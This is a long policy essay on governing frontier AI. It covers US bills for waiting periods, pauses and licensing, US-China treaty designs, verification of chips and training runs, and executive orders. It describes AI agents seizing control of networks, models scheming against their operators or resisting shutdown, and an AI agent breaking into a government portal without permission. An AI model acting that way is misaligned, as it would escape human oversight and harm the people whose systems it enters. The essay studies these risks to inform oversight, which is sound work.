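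A government could carry out part of that request, for instance by funding research on how to verify what a rival's chips are doing and by raising the subject with its allies. But an official would still have to choose the agency, the budget and the deadline. Whitesides is co-leading a bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, that fills in some of these details by directing CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. The instruction is clear and names an office, but it would only have CAISI measure the pace of progress.

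Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September and urged companies to slow down. He feared that within six to twelve months a group of AI agents could take control of "the entire internet". Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him. Trump replied that no industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax". As advice to a head of government, the essay had the same weakness as the employees' statement. It mainly asked companies to hold back, and a president who fully agreed would still have needed somebody to draft the order or the bill.

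Amodei supplied more of that in a second essay on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists his proposals for legislation:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent testing, with a government power to block unsafe models;
- outside evaluators with "employee-like access";
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further;
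- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to develop its successor.

The waiting period is the part closest to an instruction, because it specifies a number and a company's lawyer could understand most of it. Amodei wants a qualified agency to be able to extend the wait, so that people have time to study a new model before it works on the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A statute would have to specify which agency is qualified, who checks the logs, and what counts as safety work. Safety work is hard to separate from other work, because a model that fixes a bug in the training code for a safety experiment also fixes it for everyone else at the company who uses that code.

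To estimate how much a wait would slow progress, suppose a company produces a new generation of models every four months and each one doubles the time horizon. Over 18 months, that gives the 23-fold growth above. If a 90-day wait delayed every generation by the full three months, each would take seven months and the growth would be about sixfold. With a 60-day wait the growth would be eightfold, and with Anthropic's 14 days about 16-fold. These figures exaggerate the effect, because people and older models would continue the research during the wait. The wait would slow progress most in the situation Amodei worries about, in which new models do nearly all the work.

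Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Schiff described this problem in October, saying in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* that companies putting safety first risk falling behind, so voluntary restraint is hard to sustain. A law that binds all companies addresses this directly, at least inside the United States.

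### Stopping everyone at once

Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Casar answered the same evening, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." According to The Standard, his and Sanders' bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, or releasing one not yet released, until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could get up to 20 years in prison, and others a ten-year ban from the industry.

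This instruction is much clearer than a request to pace the frontier because it specifies who must stop, above what threshold and until when. The end date is the weak point, because a president who dislikes the industry could prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving posts empty, and one who likes it could end it early by rushing through some appointments and a minimal set of rules. The ban on modification could also do harm. If somebody discovers that a model already on sale will give instructions for a pathogen, its developer should be able to retrain it that day. Congress could fix both problems with a fixed end date and an exception for safety repairs.

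The permanent ban is harder to fix because it needs a legal definition of superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems, and to keep operating when someone tries to shut the system down. Models have already done the first two to some degree. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the ban would cover products now on sale, and if a system had to meet all of them, a company could train it to fail one. TechRadar also notes that computers have outperformed people at particular tasks for decades, so a regulator would have to decide how many such tasks were too many.

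Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Outside Congress, the group Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign this week to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good legislation. The calculation about SAFE's delay supports him, since legislators working at their usual speed are writing rules for models that will be obsolete. But Congress would have to pass the pause first, which would be harder than passing the legislation itself.

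### What the powers would cost

Supporters of a power to stop AI models start from the fact that a test result changes nothing by itself. Anthropic held Mythos back by choice, and a less careful company could legally have released it. Even without such a power, information helps with cyber risk, because defenders who hear about a danger can repair their systems. Some supporters conclude that information alone is useless, which is nearly right for loss of control. If evaluators find that a model schemes against its operators, the public has no patch to install, and the only useful response is to stop using the model.

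Opponents think the government would misuse the power or use it badly. Dean Ball called Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill, which would fine a company $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying, "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which quotes him, adds that time spent satisfying officials sets companies back in the global race. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei's second essay discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Those officials may well be too cautious, because the public will blame a regulator for a disaster it allowed, while hardly anyone will notice that a slow review delayed a medical discovery by a year. Setting deadlines for officials and letting judges review their decisions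 reduces these risks but doesn't remove them.

Le Pogam also thinks that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" let those companies write the rules and keep competitors out. Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A cost of $20 million a year is 2% of a $1 billion research budget and 20% of a $100 million one. Legislators can largely avoid this by exempting smaller firms. The July version of FRONTIER required audits and published safety frameworks only from companies that had at least $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. Rep. Obernolte praised that approach in a published statement for sparing smaller innovators red tape. A licensing backlog is a greater threat to newcomers, because a start-up with one model can't wait as long as a company with five.

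Representative Pramila Jayapal would put the heaviest burden on the largest firms. Under her framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority. This would not entrench today's leading companies in the way Le Pogam describes. But companies would lobby hard for each vote, and those with friends in Congress would have an advantage unrelated to safety.

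Licensing has its largest benefits and its largest harms when applied to open models. An emergency order is useless once anyone can download a model, so the regulator has only one chance to examine it, before release. The regulator will naturally be strict, so fewer open models will appear, and it becomes more likely that a few companies will control the best AI, as Ball fears. A reasonable compromise would be to require approval only before a company publishes the weights of the most capable models, and to rely on stop orders for models that stay on the developer's own computers.

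The argument about China is the most serious, because it applies even to a perfectly competent regulator. Amodei writes that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a three-month wait delayed every American generation by three months, and Chinese companies kept their current pace, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations and a twelve-month lead after four. A complete halt would erase the lead in 6 to 12 months. Chinese companies learn from American models, so they would probably slow down a little too, and tighter controls on chip exports could slow them further. The lead won't matter much to someone who thinks that the first company to build superintelligence will lose control of it. Anyone who thinks the danger lies mainly in who controls the technology should prefer narrow stop orders, which cause delay only when a particular model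 looks dangerous, at least until there is an agreement with China that both sides can verify.

### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they agree, they can pass almost anything in the House. In the Senate, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

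Trump has rejected calls to slow down and prefers what he calls "self-policing", so he seems very likely to veto a licensing bill or a pause. SAFE has one Republican sponsor. Milder ideas have more support. Moran, a Texas Republican, co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act and will help chair a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation with over two dozen members. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a similar pattern in the states, where the strictest bills failed while those close to existing industry practice became law.

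Democrats also disagree over whether federal rules should replace state ones and which committee should write them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who could chair the Commerce Committee, has a framework that would require developers to pass independent audits before release (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*), so the Senate may start from her version instead of Schiff's. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET suggested to AP that Democrats align their bills with the White House's March legislative framework, which covers subjects such as child protection and electricity prices. Trump might accept an emergency stop power as part of such a package, especially since his administration has already used one. Lawmakers are trying to put chip export controls into the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto, and could try the same with a stop order next year.

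If they succeed with SAFE and Trump signs it in July 2027, most of its measures would take effect in January 2029, the month his successor takes office. Until then, his commerce secretary would hold the emergency power and could choose never to use it.

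## Agreements between governments

A stop order from the US commerce secretary cannot bind a Chinese laboratory, and a country that slows down alone may achieve nothing except losing its lead. Some advisers therefore want a deal between the United States and China. *total research transparency would be nice* (2026), a blog post about one such plan, says the aim is to give both sides time to become confident that their systems are safe, without either worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

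Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if both countries race, 17% if only one does, and 5% if both slow down. Suppose also that each leader considers giving up the lead as bad as 10 extra points of risk. Neither country will slow down alone, because that would reduce the risk by only 3 points. But once one has slowed down, the other will join it, because that reduces the risk by 12 points. Each will slow down if it can see that the other has, so a deal may need only inspections to work.

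If the risk with one country racing is only 12%, joining a deal lowers the risk by 7 percentage points, so each country would rather cheat. The deal then also needs penalties, or something that makes the lead worth less. A leader who values the lead highly enough will refuse any deal. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump rejected global regulation and said the race to superintelligence is winner-takes-all, according to Outlook India's *Trump: ‘We Spy On China, They Spy On Us’ Before Xi Meeting*.

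### Three drafts of a deal

Miotti and Wasil, who both worked with the campaign group ControlAI, wrote *Taking control* (2023) for the British government's AI Safety Summit. It is the earliest of the three proposals compared here. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about extinction from AI for longer than almost anyone, released a full treaty text in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) is a later version of that text. Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, and dates from July 2026.

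| | Global compute cap | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is limited | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, except in one international laboratory; companies must prove safety above a lower line | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that leads towards superintelligence | The pace of frontier development, which moves to licensed sites |
| Who verifies | The international laboratory, or regulators it certifies | A technical body of the member states | Each country regulates its own companies, and the others check |
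| What follows a breach | Regulators use a "kill switch" to halt training or withdraw a model | Sanctions, sabotage and, in the last resort, armed force | The other side disables or destroys computers built since the deal |
| What a leader does first | Accept in principle that growth in training needs a limit | Start a coalition with the other leading power and locate the chips | Open talks and get the inspection tools ready |

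Miotti and Wasil propose a multinational laboratory called MAGIC (Multinational AGI Consortium). Only MAGIC would be allowed to train the largest models, in a secure facility with scientists from every member country. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union turned it down. A government could adopt a smaller part of the proposal without a treaty by having regulators hold drills to time how long they need to halt a training run or cut off access to a model already on sale.

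By the proposal's standard, the summit's result would be "adequate" if governments acknowledged the risk of extinction and agreed in principle to limit how far companies scale up their models, and "excellent" if they also agreed to concrete limits. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in recognising a potential for "catastrophic" harm, but they did not agree to any limit, even in principle.

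A fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which Miotti and Wasil thought was about the compute used to train ChatGPT, would also have become less effective as training became more efficient. With efficiency improving threefold a year, a run at the cap could match a 2023 run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years, slightly more than outside estimates for GPT-4. By now, a developer could have trained a model roughly as capable as GPT-4 without exceeding the cap.

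MIRI's draft deals with this by restricting research as well, including research that would make large training runs unnecessary. Its other limits fit together well. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could go ahead under monitoring, and any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a registered facility. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. Sixteen of them would therefore need about

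10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or five years, to reach the cap. Someone with an unregistered cluster could pass the lower line in 18 days but would struggle to reach the upper one.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. They accept this because they think racing is worse. The ban on research is probably the hardest part to enforce, since researchers can have dangerous ideas without using any chips. The provision for armed force could also lead to a war over a mistaken report about a data centre.

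The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would let AI development continue, but slowly. In its scenario, which it calls a recommendation and "not a prediction", American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Laboratories would publish their research so that no company could hide a dangerous breakthrough and no government could secretly train a model to be loyal to it.

Plan A's most original idea is to deter cheating by making each side's new data centres vulnerable to the other. Each side would hold a switch that could disable the other's centres, or the two would build them where a rival could destroy them without killing anyone in the owner's country. The Americans might build in Mongolia, for example, and the Chinese in Canada. A country that left the deal would then lose the computers that made leaving attractive. In the numbers above, this lowers the value of the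 lead from 10 points to perhaps 5, so cheating is no longer worthwhile even when joining saves only 7. But each side would keep the chips it had before the deal, so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume roughly where it stopped.

### Finding the chips

All three proposals depend on knowing who has the chips. Inspectors would start at the factories, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. They could record each chip's serial number and track the chip to a data centre. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes foreign auditors both in chip factories and at the licensed sites, or "whitesites", where the chips would go.

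A register that starts today would miss the chips that companies have already sold, including some that smugglers have moved. A register of American chips would also miss more of China's computing power each year. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may buy because it is building its own industry (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought that industry was probably many years behind. The auditors would therefore have to be in Chinese factories too.

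Plan A estimates that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in data centres large enough to declare. But if a country with the equivalent of two million H100s hid 1% of them, those 20,000 chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, 60 times MIRI's cap. With cooling, they would draw roughly 28 megawatts, about as much as a large factory, so satellites and electricity records might not reveal them. Plan A considers a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam and concludes that it would probably fail because it could not keep up with the declared projects.

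This answer works better for Plan A than for MIRI's draft. Under Plan A, the declared laboratories keep improving their models with the other 99% of the chips. There would be no such laboratories under the near-total halt in MIRI's draft, and a hidden project could have the most capable AI in the world, so a stricter treaty needs better detection.

### Inside the data centre

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can count the chips, put seals on the racks and check for undeclared network connections. But the inspectors come from a rival country, and the building holds the host country's most valuable secrets. "We spy on China, they spy on us," Trump told Fox News before he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. One solution is for engineers from both countries to jointly build monitoring devices that would report only whether the data centre had kept to the rules. Neither side would have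 to trust equipment the other had made alone.

These devices are not ready, and *Introducing Plan A* estimates that preparing them will take one to two years. It also estimates that the initial hardware will cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring will add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre. These sums are small compared with what the companies already spend, so cost is not a good reason to wait.

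Rival governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 missile treaty, Soviet inspectors lived for years outside a factory in Utah and checked what came out, and Americans did the same at Votkinsk in Russia. Missiles are easier to check than AI chips, though, because a missile is either a banned type or it isn't, while the same chip can be used both to train a forbidden model and for permitted work such as translating emails.

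### Watching the training run

Inspectors must therefore also find out what the chips are doing. A developer could save regular copies of a model during training, along with a record of the data, and lock them away under a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. Inspectors would pick some stretches of the run at random, repeat them on a secure computer and see whether they got the same model. If they repeat 3% of the stretches and the developer has lied about 100 of them, the chance of catching at least one lie is

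1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A few checks therefore accomplish much, but only for the training runs that a developer declares. To stop undeclared runs, inspectors could limit how fast groups of chips exchange data, because training a large model on many chips requires far more of this traffic than answering customers does. Reinforcement learning weakens this method because the model spends much of its training time producing answers, which looks like serving customers. Developers are also getting better at spreading training across distant sites with slow connections.

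Even good inspections produce evidence that someone has to interpret. If 300 chips are missing, an official must decide whether a clerk made a mistake or a secret project has begun, possibly while the two countries are quarrelling about something else.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Diplomacy is far from achieving any of this. American and Chinese leaders first discussed the dangers of AI at Woodside, California, in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the follow-up in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials "naturally" see an American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Even so, the two governments agreed in Peru in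 November 2024 to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

Trump's team showed little interest until Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both the US and Chinese governments in the spring of 2026. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed both a day later, but called them an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, and said the exchange would take place in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China, in its own account of the talks, also spoke of jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI.

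The two accounts differ in vocabulary but otherwise match closely, partly because they commit neither side to much. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had set no starting date for the channel and had not specified which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

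Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls again. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. This commitment goes further than the Peru accord, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement after the talks included it. China's state news agency quoted Xi as wanting to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

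Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He also said it was good to have at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what those might be, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil o AI* (2026). It is not publicly clear whether the dialogue has held its own session. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

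The planned US-China AI incident channel is the most useful measure under discussion, but it depends on domestic reporting rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo explained that each government must first require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other and find technical staff to run the channel. The United States has no federal law requiring companies to report these incidents.

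The threshold for a call matters too. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had broken into a Chinese one instead, Triolo's trigger would have required a call to Beijing, but Chan's probably would not. The lower threshold seems better, because a government that finds an American agent on its servers before anyone has told it what happened may well assume that the Pentagon sent it.

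### Advice for everyone else

Most heads of government have no frontier developer to regulate and take no part in these talks, but their governments can still test models. An international network of government testing institutes, which began in 2024 and includes Singapore and Kenya, has run joint exercises. A small institute adds most when it tests what the large ones cannot, such as whether a model's safeguards work in the local language. Researchers have found that a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply when the request is in a language with less training data.

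A country can also set conditions for selling in its market, but its leverage depends on the size of that market. A company that earns 1% of its revenue in a country may leave if the rules are expensive to follow. If twenty such countries adopt the same rules, leaving them all would cost the company 20% of its revenue. The prime minister of a small country should therefore usually copy an existing law, such as the EU's, rather than write a better one that no other country uses. Australia, which is drafting its own AI law after the Medicare breach, now faces this choice.

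A few countries control something every AI developer needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory that goes with them. The Dutch government could grant export licences only to buyers that register the chips they make with ASML's machines. That would anger customers and probably Washington, and over the years it would encourage others to build their own machines. The Netherlands may therefore gain more by using the threat to get into the negotiations than by carrying it out. Plan A would eventually include every country that controls part of the chip supply chain.

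Countries that host data centres have a simpler option. They can make planning permission or a grid connection conditional on a chip count and a right of inspection, and a local official can check that these conditions are met before the data centre is switched on. Hosting data centres for a great power under Plan A would be riskier, because the host would be agreeing that another great power might one day destroy the data centres.

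Smaller countries can also join a coalition, but they should consider its purpose. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies have a short time in which to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Members might gain influence and better access to computing power. But such a coalition would be trying to win the race that MIRI wants to stop. A leader who fears loss of control over AI would want the agreement to include safety conditions before joining.

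### Whether the plans ask too much

Plans like these mostly do not depend on governments trusting each other, although critics say they assume wiser and more trusting governments than exist. MIRI's draft relies heavily on verification because the parties do not trust each other, and Plan A gives each side a switch to the other's computers.

The criticism about wisdom is much stronger. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) argues that Plan A is incomplete because it has no real decision procedures. The plan describes in detail how to make the use of computing power visible, but someone must also decide when a model is safe enough for the next step and what to do if Washington and Beijing disagree. Whoever decides will control the most valuable technology in the world and may find reasons to keep it scarce, which a stronger inspection system would not prevent.

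Others object that superintelligence may not be close, in which case a slowdown would delay useful medicines with no benefit. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people must avoid the risks in order to enjoy the growth. That won't persuade someone who doubts the risks, but they might accept an agreement whose limits begin only under certain conditions, for example if AI pushed economic growth above 10% a year or if a model copied itself onto other computers without permission. A sceptic who expects neither gives up little by signing. The growth trigger would probably come too late, since a model could be very dangerous before it raised growth that much.

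Supporters of detailed plans can argue, as Klein did about bills, that the text of a treaty has to exist before the crisis. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and offer it as a direction for research and policy. The events of 2026 partly support this argument. In May, an expert on AI policy told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. Mythos had already begun to change that, and four months later the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue and an emergency channel. The crisis led them to adopt an idea that diplomats had been discussing since 2023, but nobody had settled the details that would make the channel work.

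This supports preparing the monitoring tools more than it supports perfecting the treaty. If monitoring devices take up to two years to build, a president who wants a deal the week after a disaster will have no way to verify it, however good the text is. Building them now requires no trust in China and does not commit the United States to slowing down. For Miami, an adviser could offer something smaller: a one-page definition of an incident, a 24-hour deadline, and the name of the office on each side that will answer.

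## What a head of government can order without a new law

A president could send Beijing that one-page definition without asking Congress. Much of what the AI safety community has proposed to the White House also needs no new law, because it relies on staff, money and legal powers the government already has.

### Four lists for one reader

The White House's 2025 request for ideas for its AI Action Plan drew more than 8,000 replies, according to Brakel's *The White House AI Action Plan*. Jason Van Beek, who had worked for the Republican senator John Thune for 20 years, wrote the Future of Life Institute's reply. He tailored it to the White House, with a first heading about protecting the presidency "from power loss to an out-of-control AI".

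The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a research organisation, summarizes its reply in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*. The fund wants the government to keep advanced chips away from dangerous buyers, deter rivals from reckless projects and keep American industry ahead. In its own reply, Anthropic predicted very powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027 and asked the government, among other things, to test models, tighten chip controls and help laboratories protect their secrets.

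*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post for the AI Futures Project, gives a fourth list. He finds that many proposals look good until he traces their effects, and he is confident about only a few. He wants officials to understand what the laboratories are building and how fast, which he calls "situational awareness", and he wants the United States to prepare for a deal with China.

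The table shows how ten recommendations from these lists score on the six-part test for actionable advice. The scores are rough judgements, and "yes" means the answer to the question can be found in the document or in existing law.

| Source | Recommendation | Actor | Power | Coverage | Deadline | Check | Why it might lower the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Office in the National Security Council to follow superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Earlier warning |
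| Future of Life Institute | Reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Faster repairs |
| Future of Life Institute | Chips that switch off unless officials renew their licence | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | A way to stop a dangerous model |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | More intelligence on foreign frontier AI | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Fewer surprises |
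| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Location checks in advanced chips | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Less smuggling |
| Anthropic | Keep the testing institute and its agreements with companies | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Knowledge of what models can do |
| Anthropic | Security clearances and secure channels for laboratories | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Less theft of models |
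| Marsh | Joint committee of Congress on AGI | Yes | Not the president's | Yes | Partly | Partly | Better-informed lawmakers |
| Marsh | Register of AI chips | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | A deal that both sides can verify |
| Marsh | Equipment that stops a data centre from training models | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | The same |

The missing deadlines are the easiest to supply, since a president can add a date to almost any instruction. Missing legal authority is harder to supply. The Future of Life Institute wants NIST to set the 72-hour rule, but NIST cannot punish a company that ignores it. The Commerce Department can attach conditions to chip exports, but that power doesn't cover chips that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas. Only Congress can create Marsh's joint committee.

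All four lists recommend gathering better information, and all but Anthropic's recommend some way to locate AI chips. They differ on what the information is for. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wants offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals from high-risk projects, while Marsh fears that preparing to sabotage Chinese data centres could provoke an attack. But a register of chips would help a president enforce export controls or negotiate a treaty, so a leader who hasn't decided between racing and negotiating can start a register now.

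Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, says almost all of the 8,000 replies agreed that NIST would be a good body to oversee AI. Such broad agreement is hard to believe among so many replies, but the idea clearly had wide support. Brakel also complains that AI companies lobbied for less important things, such as a tax credit for training people to install air conditioning in data centres.

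### Hiring people who understand the models

The American testing centre, CAISI, is underfunded and has no permanent director. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each specialist costs $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, that would cover 25 people and leave nothing for computing. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Officials recently renamed it CAISSI to fit Trump's preferred term.

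Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring it more money and attention. Both could happen, and a president who wanted the centre to have more money and attention without its findings being softened could order it to publish them.

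Marsh lists several ways to bring in experts quickly. The government can appoint consultants directly, or borrow staff from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, with the home institution paying most of the salary. It could also use a part of the Defense Production Act that provides for a reserve of civilian executives. He expects trouble if agencies hire only people who share the administration's politics or put them under managers who know nothing about AI. Borrowed staff may also go easy on the organisation that pays them.

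British prime minister Rishi Sunak is the best example of a leader who acted on this kind of advice. In April 2023 his government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. One of its original aims was to give Britain its own AI capability. That month Ian Hogarth, who invested in AI companies, warned in the Financial Times about a race to "God-like AI". Sunak made him chair of the taskforce in June, and Hogarth recruited researchers and concentrated on safety. In November, at the AI Safety Summit, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent body, now called the AI Security Institute.

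Nobody can say how much any one adviser mattered, but Sunak had an instruction he could carry out. It needed a chair, a budget and a date (which the summit supplied), but no act of Parliament. The institute's main weakness has been that it has no such act behind it. Sunak said in June 2023 that three leading laboratories would give Britain early access to their models, but he had no way to make them do so. In 2026 the obstacle was a foreign government. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relays a report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release, and dropped the request by October.

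### Controlling chips

Export controls are the strongest power over AI that a US president already has. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send listed technology abroad, and anyone who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

The department needs a line between AI chips and ordinary ones. Its rules of October 2023 multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. One threshold was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 scored

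624 × 8 = 4,992,

so it needed a licence. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay below the line, scored 296 × 8 = 2,368. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and a few months later it agreed to allow sales. Officials can change these controls within days, which helps when a company finds a way round them but makes the policy hard for anyone to rely on.

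The case for the controls is that they slow down rivals. A laboratory with a third of the chips needs three times as long for the same training run, 270 days instead of 90. A longer American lead could give laboratories time for safety work, if they choose to use it for that. Anthropic wanted tighter controls, though it also competes with Chinese developers.

Marsh is not sure that chip controls do more good than harm. The controls encourage smuggling, which makes a later agreement harder to verify, and they push China to build its own chip industry. A country that expects to lose the race may also be more willing to negotiate, though one that expects to win may see no reason to. Marsh is more hopeful about controls on chipmaking machines, particularly if the United States relaxes its chip controls for buyers who accept chips that report their location. This combination seems best because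 it gives buyers a reason to cooperate and inspectors location reports to check.

### Protecting laboratories and preparing for emergencies

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer's safeguards and the government's stop orders no longer matter much. Karnofsky and Anthropic both wanted the government to help prevent such theft, and it has started to. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with companies on protecting data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says this could include joint testing and technical support. The Future of Life Institute would go further and require AI companies to prove their security is good enough before they get privileged access to the power grid.

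Marsh objects that the highest level of protection, which would keep out even foreign governments, could make it easier to build something dangerous in secret. Leaks are one way outsiders learn how far a laboratory has got. The answer is to pair the security help with government access, so that officials can still see the laboratory's progress.

A crisis plan costs less than any of these measures. It should say who answers an emergency call at any hour, who makes decisions, and which legal powers they can use. The Future of Life Institute asked for emergency response arrangements between the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, civilian agencies and industry. The Australian government's slow response to OpenAI's email is a good reason to practise the plan beforehand. Officials should also draft the necessary orders in advance, because they won't have time to work out the legal basis during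 a crisis.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump's June order takes up part of this advice. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives officials 30 days to strengthen the government's own cyber defences and to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share software flaws and coordinate the repairs. It gives them 60 days to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists, devise a classified test of models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework a developer can:

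1. ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model";
2. give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it;
3. work with officials to choose those partners.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that some people had pushed to make the framework mandatory, but David Sacks got them to accept a voluntary one and a 30-day window. It also reported that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for the clause against mandatory licensing.

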